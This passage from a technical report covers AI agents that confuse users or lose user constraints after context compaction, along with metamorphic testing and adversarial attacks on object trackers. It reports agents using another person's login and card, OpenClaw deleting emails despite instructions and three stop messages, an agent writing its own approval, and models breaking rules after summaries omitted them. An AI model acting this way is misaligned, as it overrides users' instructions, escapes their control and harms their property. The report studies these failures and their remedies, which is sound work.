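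Tests that check only whether the agent completed its task can miss this error. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. In one of those runs, the agent bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### Keeping identity outside the text

The last row of the table shows why the owner's name must come from a reliable source. The model cannot tell from a note whether the name in it is correct, and statements in the prompt are no more reliable. When So and colleagues added an unverified claim that the agent had permission to use a named person's account, two models used the account in nine and eight of ten runs, and in none without the claim. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) argues that an application must never turn a model's judgement about who someone is into an authenticated identity or a permission.

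The harness is better suited to do this because it has a record of which account sent each message. It can store the account's identifier with every fact and check that identifier before a tool runs, regardless of what the model infers from the text. Similarly, the harness could have prevented the unwanted publication of Dwyer's article by requiring a click or a message that came directly from the user.

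These identifiers can fail too. In 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's names, billing addresses and partial card numbers. According to tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a cancelled request had left data in a shared connection, and the next request on that connection received the previous user's response.

Giving each user a separate memory protects better against mixing users up. In So and colleagues' comparison, only dividing the memory by user completely stopped other people's logins from reaching the prompt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments with simulated users in which separate stores, an ownership filter, and an ownership check on the retrieved text could each block such leaks.

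None of these measures stops an agent from drifting into its partner's role, since the harness can correctly record which agent wrote a message even when the message favours the wrong side. The measures also identify only the account, so if Dana and Omar share the shop's login, it cannot show which of them is typing. Dana and Omar would need separate logins or another way to confirm who is asking.

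### Delegation and shared knowledge

Strict separation also blocks things that users want. Dana may well want Omar to pay bills from her card while she is away, but a rule that people may use only their own permissions would prevent it. The tests by So and colleagues left out authorised delegation.

To support delegation, the assistant has to record who gave the permission, who may use it, for what, up to what amount and until when, as well as an owner's name. The harness could then check Omar's login against the record before each payment, but creating the record is harder. If Dana writes "Omar can handle the bills this week", a model has to work out whether she means all bills or only those under her usual limit, so it would be safest to have her confirm the terms.

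A team also needs some facts in common, such as a supplier's new address. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes that writing something to shared memory should never silently widen the range of people it applies to. One user's definition of "last year" would then apply only to that user until someone deliberately adopted it for the team.

The rule still requires the assistant to decide how widely each fact applies. "The supplier is closed on Fridays" is useful to everyone in the shop. "I don't work on Fridays" describes only Dana, but Omar needs to know it when he plans a meeting with her. The assistant must not conclude that Omar has Fridays off too.

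## How summarising a long session changes the task

An assistant can identify its user correctly and still lose part of what that user asked for. During a job that lasts for hours, the harness may replace most of the conversation with a summary. The model then works from the summary's description of the task, which may omit conditions the user still expects it to meet.

Developers call this replacement *compaction*. The conditions at risk are *side constraints*, which *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a user's requirements or preferences about how the system should carry out a task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to email Sarah that they will be late, and to show them every draft from now on before sending it. If the summary omits that condition, the task is the same, but the assistant may send emails the user hasn't seen. The constraint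 also applies to later emails, until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends.

### From a conversation to a summary

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its *context window*. Compaction frees up space in four steps:

1. **Trigger.** The harness compares the length of the conversation with a threshold. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, the default is 150,000 tokens, according to AWS's *Compaction*. Many coding agents wait until the window is 90% to 95% full, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, note.
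2. **Summary.** The harness asks a model to summarise the conversation. One standard prompt from Anthropic requests anything that would help the work continue, such as the current state and next steps, and does not mention constraints. The "Pi" prompt, which the agent OpenClaw uses, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.
3. **Replacement.** The summary takes the place of the earlier messages. Anthropic's software drops everything before it, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*, while OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that OpenClaw keeps the most recent messages intact.
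4. **Continuation.** The model carries on from the summary. By default, OpenClaw doesn't notify the user that anything has happened.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, language models summarised 100,000 tokens in about 350 to 860. Cim, Topcu and colleagues found in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) that summaries grew only about threefold when the original text grew 48-fold. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. When they summarised the same conversation ten times, the summaries varied in length and content, so whether a summary keeps an instruction depends partly on chance.

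A summary can also change the task. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary recorded the task as removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. In another case, an agent had identified a performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent then researched the wrong man. Most of the failures, about 90%, came from omissions rather than distortions like these. When the model reads only the summary, an omission has the same effect as a reset, even if the harness keeps the full conversation on file.

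### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she said she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent then lost the instruction.

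Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. The agent continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

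Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored three new messages. Readers pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop". But none of Yue's messages consisted of that word alone.

The original cause isn't fully settled either. When another user suggested that OpenClaw might have had standing instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

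Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Weeks of success with the test inbox had made her confident, but a small inbox was unlikely to trigger compaction, so those weeks probably never tested the step that failed. Her instruction also existed only in the chat. Tom's Hardware notes that a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction, and the agent added one there afterwards.

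### Repeating the incident

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion. The delete tool worked without separate approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard.

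The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different messages, which gave 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The zero is less certain than it looks, because the 100 sessions branched from only 20 original conversations.

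The summary included the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, although the Pi prompt has a heading for constraints. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%).

Restating the instruction more than halved the failures but did not eliminate them. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Some failures may have remained because restating the instruction leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the restated instruction conflicted with a goal that the user had never set.

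### How often constraints survive

Wang and colleagues measured the problem more widely by adding 15 side constraints, one at a time, to long conversations. The constraints ranged from "use metric, not imperial" to a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf. Another model then judged whether each constraint was still present after compaction.

The table shows the share of constraints that survived when they appeared in the first user message. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

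| Model and summary prompt | Work with tools | Online research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

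The reported average of 17% includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns. Both retained almost nothing, and without them the average is about 23%. The results range from 0% to 98%, so neither average is a good guide to any particular system.

Chats were probably hardest because each one combined about 128 separate conversations. A summary of so many topics has little room for an instruction from the first message. Real users may seldom have so many conversations in one session. But no method retained more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests.

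Summaries were more likely to keep constraints stated later in the conversation. In the tasks with tools, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of constraints from the start of the conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. With the Anthropic prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" to the user's message increased the share of constraints kept from 9% to 22%.

Losing a constraint when the conversation was summarised had almost the same effect as never stating it. In a test with six of the constraints, gpt-oss-120b had to respond to requests by writing an answer or using a tool. It complied 73% of the time with the full conversation, 32% with the summary, and 28% when nobody had stated the constraint. When the researchers added the constraint after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%. The model could follow the constraints, but did so most reliably when they were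 close to the request.

### High scores despite missing rules

Salle and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2026 on three tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. With the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 had about 15 compactions per run instead of two, but its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similarly stable. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reached the threshold.

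The programming task had three rules against cheating: the agent had to write an original program, could not copy the existing one and could not use the internet. These rules appeared only in the first message, so once a summary omitted one, the next summary had no source from which to restore it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

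The prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted the fewest rules, an average of 0.51 per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The scores stayed high because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their files. Suppose Dana asks an agent to build a gift-card page for the shop's website and sets two conditions.

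| Dana's instruction | What the agent can find on disk after compaction |
|---|---|
| Build a gift-card page. | A half-finished page |
| Don't change the checkout code. | A checkout file that looks like any other |
| Show me each change before you publish it. | Nothing |

Even if the summary describes the task badly, the agent can tell what Dana wants from the half-finished page. But it can't detect a ban by looking at the files, because a file it must not touch looks the same as one it hasn't reached yet.

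Salle and colleagues found this pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, about six times the rate. One explanation is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without these rules, although it will do the task incorrectly.

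The summaries kept 81% of the constraints in these sessions, far more than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The sessions came from Claude Code, which uses different models and prompts. Many of the constraints also described the product being built, so they were directly relevant to the work the summary had to describe.

### Whether agents break the missing rules

Omitting a rule from a summary does no harm if the rule never matters again, so Salle and colleagues checked what the agents did next. In the real coding sessions, half of the omitted rules never came up again. Agents broke seven of the 24 that did (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). In the programming tests, they broke an omitted rule in 0.6% of cases and a retained one in 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

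Compaction couldn't explain many of the violations by Claude Opus 4.6. The model broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of those it did so before the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much stronger effect by giving models requests they could not fulfil without breaking a rule. Each test stated the rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then added enough routine work to require compaction before making the request. With the full conversation available, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

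A further test of GLM-5.1 showed that the model broke the rule because the summary left it out. The model never broke the rule when it had the full conversation, even a long one. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When the researcher put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

GLM-5.1 did well in the main experiment because of the summaries it wrote. On five office policies, it broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model. A company that uses a cheaper model to write summaries may make an otherwise reliable agent break rules more often.

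The effect also depended on the type of rule. Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. For dangerous actions, such as deleting a live database, the increase was only six points, because models often refuse these without being told to. Tests that use only obviously dangerous requests would miss most of the effect.

The two sets of results are compatible because Chen made a forbidden request immediately after every compaction, while the agents in the other study often had no reason to break the missing rule. The risk of losing a rule depends on how often it becomes relevant and what the model would do without it. Losing an instruction to wait before deleting emails is risky because the rest of the task gives the agent a reason to delete them.

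### Ways to keep constraints

The simplest remedy is a better summary prompt. Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint. In the chats, the share of constraints kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, so most were still lost.

Extracting constraints separately worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness added after every summary. This retained 90% to 95% of constraints across the three kinds of session and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. It took at most 13 seconds of processing per 100,000 tokens.

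These scores measure how many constraints the extractor found, but don't count the one-off requests it wrongly made permanent. To avoid that mistake, its prompt limits it to instructions that would clearly still apply after the user moves on to an unrelated question. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox, so the extractor might have discarded it. The tests did not include the inbox task.

Pinning protects the exact wording of a rule. The harness keeps the rule outside the text to be summarised and reinserts it after each compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, so pinning did not make them too cautious. Pinning works well with extraction, because a rule must be identified before the harness can pin it.

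**Earlier compaction** gives the model less text to summarise. In one kind of session, about 90% of constraints survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. But an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so about ten times as often as one that waits for 100,000. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a constraint, the constraint would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten, which is no better than the 36% for a single compaction at 100,000 tokens with the best open model. The comparison is rough, since a constraint already in a short summary may be easier to keep, but frequent compaction does create more opportunities to lose each constraint.

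Summarising a long session also takes time. Cim and colleagues found that compacting at 16,000 tokens took 51% to 62% of the total running time for two small models, compared with 9% to 15% at 96,000. They propose dividing the conversation into blocks and summarising them in parallel, which saves time and produces longer summaries. Their tests measured answers to questions and did not include side constraints.

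A saved transcript preserves the whole conversation, but the agent has to search it. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. This did not improve the scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores don't show whether the transcripts helped agents follow rules, but an agent whose summary omits a ban has no particular reason to search for one. Transcripts are more useful for checking afterwards what the user said.

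Another approach is to check the summary before using it. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, lets the agent continue with the full conversation while another process writes the summary. A model then checks whether the summary contains the goals, facts and constraints behind the agent's latest steps, and corrects the summary if necessary. This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. However, the check covered only two to four steps on average, so it could miss a rule that matters only later in the session.

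All of these remedies rely on the model to obey the text it receives, and the inbox experiment shows that it may not. Requiring a click from the user could have stopped the publication of Dwyer's article, and would also work for deleting emails. It would not work for a request to prefer original sources, so pinning remains useful there.

### When a constraint ends

A system that preserves every constraint will eventually enforce some that the user has withdrawn. The extractor that Wang and colleagues describe adds new constraints to its list and skips duplicates, but it never removes old ones. If Yue had reviewed the agent's suggestions and told it to go ahead, the list would still have contained the instruction not to act.

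When users withdraw an instruction, they often don't make clear how much of it they are withdrawing. Suppose Dana has told the agent to show her each change to the website before publishing it.

| Dana's next message | What should happen to the constraint |
|---|---|
| "That looks good. Publish it." | It stays in force. She has approved one change. |
| "Don't bother me with spelling corrections." | It stays in force, with an exception. |
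| "From now on, publish without asking." | It ends. |
| "Great, the gift-card page is finished." | It ends if it covered only that page. Otherwise it stays. |

A list that only grows would contain both the original rule and the message that ended it, and the model would have to decide between them after every compaction. The start and end times in Deng and Sinchaisri's memory program are a better pattern. A record of a constraint could hold its exact wording, the tasks it covers, the message that created it and any message that ended it.

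With such a record, only an action by the user would end a constraint. If a summary left the constraint out, that would not count as a withdrawal, and the harness could restore it.

If the agent misses a withdrawal, Dana only has to approve a change she no longer wanted to see. But if it wrongly infers one, it may publish something she would have rejected. So when her message is ambiguous, the agent should ask her what she meant, at least before it does anything that is hard to undo.

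The system must also check who lifted the constraint. In the inbox experiment, one agent wrote its own approval and acted on it, much as Claude Code did when it published Dwyer's article. Chen argues that a model can't reliably tell a real policy change from text that looks like one, so the change has to come through a trusted channel outside the conversation. For Dana, that could be a settings page that lists the current constraints and lets only her remove them.

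## How to test whether a relabelled entity keeps its history

Ordinary tests miss many of the errors that relabelling causes, because an agent can lose one of its user's conditions and still finish the job, and a tracker can split a car's history in two without lowering its main scores. Some checks can find these errors without known correct answers by looking only for outputs that contradict each other. A more direct test runs the same case twice and changes only the label.

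### One object, one class

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formal language for requirements on perception software. A program can check recorded output against a requirement written in STPL. One requirement is that a newly detected object must get a class within one second and then keep it until the object disappears. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

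□ ∀a@x [ (C(a, x) = 0 ⇒ ◇(τ ≤ x + 1 ∧ □ C(a, τ) > 0)) ∧ (C(a, x) > 0 ⇒ □ C(a, τ) = C(a, x)) ]

- □ means "now and at every later moment", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment".
- ∀a@x takes each object a in turn and stores the current time, in seconds, as x.
- τ is the time at which the program evaluates that part of the formula.
- C(a, τ) is the class of object a at time τ, with 0 for no class.

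The part before ∧ ("and") requires an object without a class to get one within a second and always have one from then on. The part after it requires an object that already has a class to keep that class in every later frame.

The paper applies the formula to six frames from the KITTI driving dataset, labelled by a detector called SqueezeDet. This is the record for object 2, with box widths calculated from the published coordinates:

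| Time | Label | Confidence | Width of box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | cyclist | 0.75 | 211 pixels |
| 0.04 s | cyclist | 0.57 | 206 pixels |
| 0.08 s | pedestrian | 0.65 | 213 pixels |
| 0.12 s | cyclist | 0.59 | 212 pixels |
| 0.16 s | pedestrian | 0.80 | 107 pixels |
| 0.20 s | cyclist | 0.62 | 189 pixels |

The record breaks the rule at 0.08 seconds, when the label changes from "cyclist" to "pedestrian". The paper suggests a looser rule that requires the right class in at least four of five frames. Object 2 would fail that too, since it is labelled a cyclist in only three of any five consecutive frames.

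The box widths suggest that the two "pedestrian" labels have different causes. At 0.08 seconds the box is about as wide as before, so the detector probably gave the same object a new label. At 0.16 seconds the box is half as wide and almost matches a narrower "pedestrian" box that had a different identifier one frame earlier, so the identifier has probably moved to another box. The formula treats both as a change of class because it assumes the identifiers are correct, and the paper acknowledges that some in this example are not.

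The rule also can't show whether an object's history survives a change of label.

| What the tracker does when the label changes | Result under the rule | Earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the number and uses the earlier positions | fails | used |
| Keeps the number and ignores the earlier positions (a reset) | fails | lost |
| Opens a new number (a split) | passes | lost |

Only the tracker that splits the object passes, because each of its numbers has a single class. A tracker that matches detections only within a class always passes this part of the rule, no matter how many histories it cuts short.

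For cases without reliable identifiers, the paper offers a substitute that compares objects whose boxes overlap between frames. But their classes must also match, so the substitute would leave out any object whose label had changed.

Under a different STPL rule, if an object detected with high confidence vanishes far from the edge of the image, something else must be blocking it from view. The researchers used this rule to check which cars were labelled "largely occluded" in KITTI's public data, and did find inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 video sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to find three frames with a suspect label. These results concern labels for hidden objects and don't show how often classes change.

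### Short checks written by developers

Developers can write similar checks without learning a formal logic. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, define a *model assertion* as a piece of code that examines a model's inputs and outputs and reports when something looks wrong. For one common type, the *consistency assertion*, the developer supplies three things:

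1. A way to find the identifier of each output.
2. The attributes that should stay the same for one identifier.
3. A time T, such that nothing should appear or disappear for less than T seconds.

In television news, the identifier could be a presenter's name and the attributes gender and hair colour. In heart recordings, Kang and colleagues set T to 30 seconds because doctors need at least that much signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The assertion reports an error if the model's diagnosis changes and then changes back within those 30 seconds.

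The same pattern occurs when a detector labels a car as a bus for three frames. A cyclist who dismounts and walks away would not fit the pattern, because the label changes only once.

To test the assertions' reliability, Kang and colleagues checked 50 random examples flagged by each of six assertions. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% contained a real error by the model. The model was highly confident in some of these errors, so a search for uncertain outputs would have missed them.

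These figures don't show how many errors the assertions missed. In a separate test, a labelling company put boxes and classes on vehicles in 1,000 frames of street video, and 32 of its 469 labels were wrong. An assertion that each object should have the same label in every frame caught only four of the 32. One likely reason is that this assertion can't detect a consistent mistake, such as a person labelling the same van as a car in every frame.

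Flagged frames can also be used to retrain a detector. Kang and colleagues retrained a vehicle detector on 1,000 frames, most of which the assertions had flagged because vehicles flickered in and out of view. The software filled in the missing boxes from neighbouring frames, without human labelling. The detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 on another day of video from the same street.

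### Checks that run during a drive

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that applies such rules while the perception software is running. It stores recent frames in a buffer and evaluates each rule as a new frame arrives. They connected it to a driving simulator and monitored a detector and a tracker with two rules:

- **Consistent detections:** if an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, the same identifier must have appeared in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
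- **Smooth movement:** at least 30% of an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame.

Neither rule mentions class, but the rule on consistent detections can catch a split that the one-class rule would miss. When a tracker gives a relabelled car a new number in the middle of the image, that number has no predecessor, so the rule can report it. The rule would also report a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, so a person or another program would have to separate the real splits from the other reports.

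The smooth-movement rule is meant to catch wrong links between objects. It would have missed the apparent wrong link in the KITTI example, because the narrow box lies entirely inside the previous frame's wide box.

Checking either rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. A camera that takes ten frames a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, far more than the checks needed. However, going from five objects to ten made the checks roughly 30 times slower, which could matter at a busy junction. Balakrishnan and colleagues report these times but not how many failures the rules caught.

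A reset would pass both PerceMon rules because the number and the boxes stay the same. To catch one, engineers would also have to check the predictions, for example with a rule against physically impossible changes in speed. If a car's predicted speed drops from 15 m/s to zero in a tenth of a second, the implied deceleration is 150 m/s², about 20 times what hard braking can achieve. Such a rule would probably have flagged the Tempe software's changing predictions for Herzberg.

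### Running the same case twice

All these rules depend on a label changing by itself. Testers can also change a label deliberately and compare the results, which is a form of *metamorphic testing*. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) explains the general method with an online shop. Testers can't easily tell whether a search has returned exactly the right products. But if they repeat the search with a filter for one region, every product in the new list should also be in the old one. If any product is missing from the old list, there is a fault somewhere.

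For relabelling, the expected relation is that the same history with a new label should give the same answer to a question that depends only on the history. The test needs three versions of each case:

1. **Unchanged:** the entity keeps its label. This shows whether the system can answer the question at all.
2. **Relabelled:** the entity stays the same and its label changes. The system should still use the history.
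3. **Replaced:** a different entity takes its place, also with a new label. The system should not apply the old history to it.

Without the replaced version, a system could get a perfect score by treating everything as one entity. The following cases would suit a tracker, a language model and an agent.

| System | History | Relabelled | Replaced | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | A "buoy" approaches at 2 m/s. | The same boxes now have the label "kayak". | The object goes behind a barge, and a stationary kayak of another colour comes into view. | How fast is the object moving? |
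| Language model | Norvale owes a bank $2 million. | "Norvale is now called Kestrel." | "Norvale has closed. Kestrel, an unrelated company, has moved into its offices." | How much does Kestrel owe? |
| Agent | Dana wants to see every change to the gift-card page before the agent publishes it. | Dana starts calling it the voucher page. | The page is finished, and Dana asks for a page of opening hours. | Does the agent have to show her the next change? |

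In the relabelled cases, the correct answers are 2 m/s, $2 million and yes. In the replaced cases, the tracker should not report 2 m/s, the model should answer that the text doesn't give Kestrel's debt, and the agent may publish without asking. Each replaced case must contain enough evidence of the replacement, because otherwise even a perfect system could only guess.

The correct answer to the question must also not depend on the label. A good tracker may predict different paths for a buoy and a kayak, so a changed forecast would not prove that it had lost the object's history. It is better to ask for the object's current speed, which follows from the recorded positions.

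For a tracker, testers can edit the class in a stored file of detections without changing the boxes or confidence scores. For a language model, they have to add a sentence that gives the new name, so they should add an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place in the unchanged version. An agent may behave differently on each run, so testers should start all three versions from the same saved state and run each one more than once.

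If the system loses an entity's history after a label change, a new identifier suggests that it split the entity into two records, while an unchanged identifier suggests that it reset the existing record. With a language model, the tester can instead ask whether Norvale and Kestrel are the same company.

### Counting both errors

Suppose a team writes 100 cases in all three versions. The system answers 90 of the unchanged cases and 76 of the relabelled ones correctly. Matching the two versions of each case gives more detail:

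| | Right after relabelling | Wrong after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the original label** | 72 | 18 |
| **Wrong with the original label** | 4 | 6 |

The system answered 90 cases correctly with the original label and lost the history in 18 of them (20%) after the label changed. The six cases it got wrong both times can't show whether relabelling had an effect. It got another four right only after the change, which suggests that some answers vary by chance, so chance may also explain a few of the 18. Running the unchanged version twice would show how often answers differ when the label stays the same.

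If the system wrongly uses the old history in 12 of 100 replaced cases, its merge error rate is 12%. With that sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

The next table compares this system, A, with three others. The last column adds a control in which a different entity arrives with the same label, like a second kayak coming out from behind the barge.

| System | Relabelled: history lost | Replaced, new label: old history used | Replaced, same label: old history used |
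|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a new record whenever the label changes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Never opens a new record | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 20% | 12% | 25% |
| B | 8% | 30% | 35% |

If a test had only relabelled cases, a system that never opens a new record would rank first. The last column also reveals any system that decides by label alone, which would otherwise get every replacement right.

Whether A or B is better depends on how often entities are replaced rather than relabelled. In the ferry example, there was about one replacement for every 100 relabellings on open water. With 1,000 relabellings and 10 replacements, A would make about 201 errors and B about 83. Behind the barge, there were five replacements for every two relabellings. With 200 relabellings and 500 replacements, A would make 100 errors and B 166. Averaging the two error rates into one score would hide this difference,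 and so would any test set whose mix of cases differs from the mix in actual use.

These totals weight both errors equally. For a payment assistant, a merge error that lets one person spend another's money should count far more than a split error that makes the assistant ask again.

### What metamorphic tests have found

Published metamorphic tests come close to this design but usually change something else. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) lists a relation in which the tester shuffles the class names in a classifier's data. The program should then give everything it used to call A the name that replaced A. This tests whether the program depends on its class names, but it involves no history.

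*MultiTest* (2024) describes a test for driving software that combines cameras and lidar. The test inserts an extra object into a recorded scene, and the software should detect the new object as well as everything it detected before. Requiring exactly equal outputs would cause many false alarms, according to the paper, because bounding boxes shift slightly from one run to the next. A relabelling test for trackers needs a similar tolerance. If the estimated speed varies by 0.1 m/s between identical runs, a change from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s after relabelling is not evidence that the tracker lost the object's history.

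*Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to software that predicts where people will walk. Such software is a natural place to test for resets like those in the Tempe crash.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how reliable such tests are. The researchers manually checked 967 cases in which a model's answers had broken an expected relation. On average, 62% were real faults.

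Some false alarms arose because a question had more than one right answer. For example, a model might call David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" in one run and its writer in the next. If the same share of the 18 lost histories in the example above were false alarms, only about 11 would be real. Testers should therefore read the flagged cases before they publish a rate. Questions with a single short answer, such as the amount of a debt, should cause fewer false alarms.

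In the same study, tests with known correct answers found more faults overall than metamorphic tests did, but the metamorphic tests needed no human labelling and found some faults that the others missed. The paired test for relabelling combines the two approaches, because the person who writes each case knows its correct answer.

The closest example for agents is Chen's compaction experiment, which compared summaries that differed only in whether they included a rule. It had no control condition in which the rule had really ended.

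### When someone causes the error on purpose

A tracker that handles accidental label changes well may still fail against a deliberate attack. Trackers have some protection because they ignore brief detection errors. At 30 frames per second, a recommended setting is to open a track after six detections and delete it after 60 misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calculated that an attack that only hides an object would have to succeed in more than 98% of frames to erase its track, a rate no known attack could reach.

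In a test on 20 clips of real driving, a few false detections could disrupt tracking more than hiding the object did. False detections in three consecutive frames separated a vehicle from its track almost every time, while attacks that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time. False detections in a single frame worked in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker's motion filter gave new detections.

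The tracker's tolerance for errors then prolongs the effect. The misdirected track can last for two seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 40 m. The real vehicle is missing from the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds, or 4 m at that speed, until a new track opens. Deleting unmatched tracks sooner would shorten the false track but would also lose more real objects that are briefly hidden. Jia and colleagues altered recorded video and did not test the attack on a road.

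Later work showed that an attacker doesn't need false detections. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) studied people who move so that the tracker gives their number to somebody else. The camera and detector work normally, but the tracker makes a merge error. A security system could then follow the wrong person, or a car could predict one pedestrian's path from another's movements.

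The table shows how often this worked with a fixed surveillance camera. The figures in brackets are the rates at which the tracker confused two people without an attack.

| Tracker | Simulation, identical appearance | Real people, similar clothes | Real people, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
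| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The simulated attacker could calculate each movement exactly, which a person on foot cannot do. Deep OC-SORT, which compares appearance as well as motion, did better when people wore different clothes. Clothing made no consistent difference to SORT and OC-SORT, which use motion alone.

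Appearance alone is also a poor defence. DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, confused two people in different clothes in 22.5% to 30% of trials without any attack. Across all the real-world tests, attacks on it succeeded 50% to 75% of the time.

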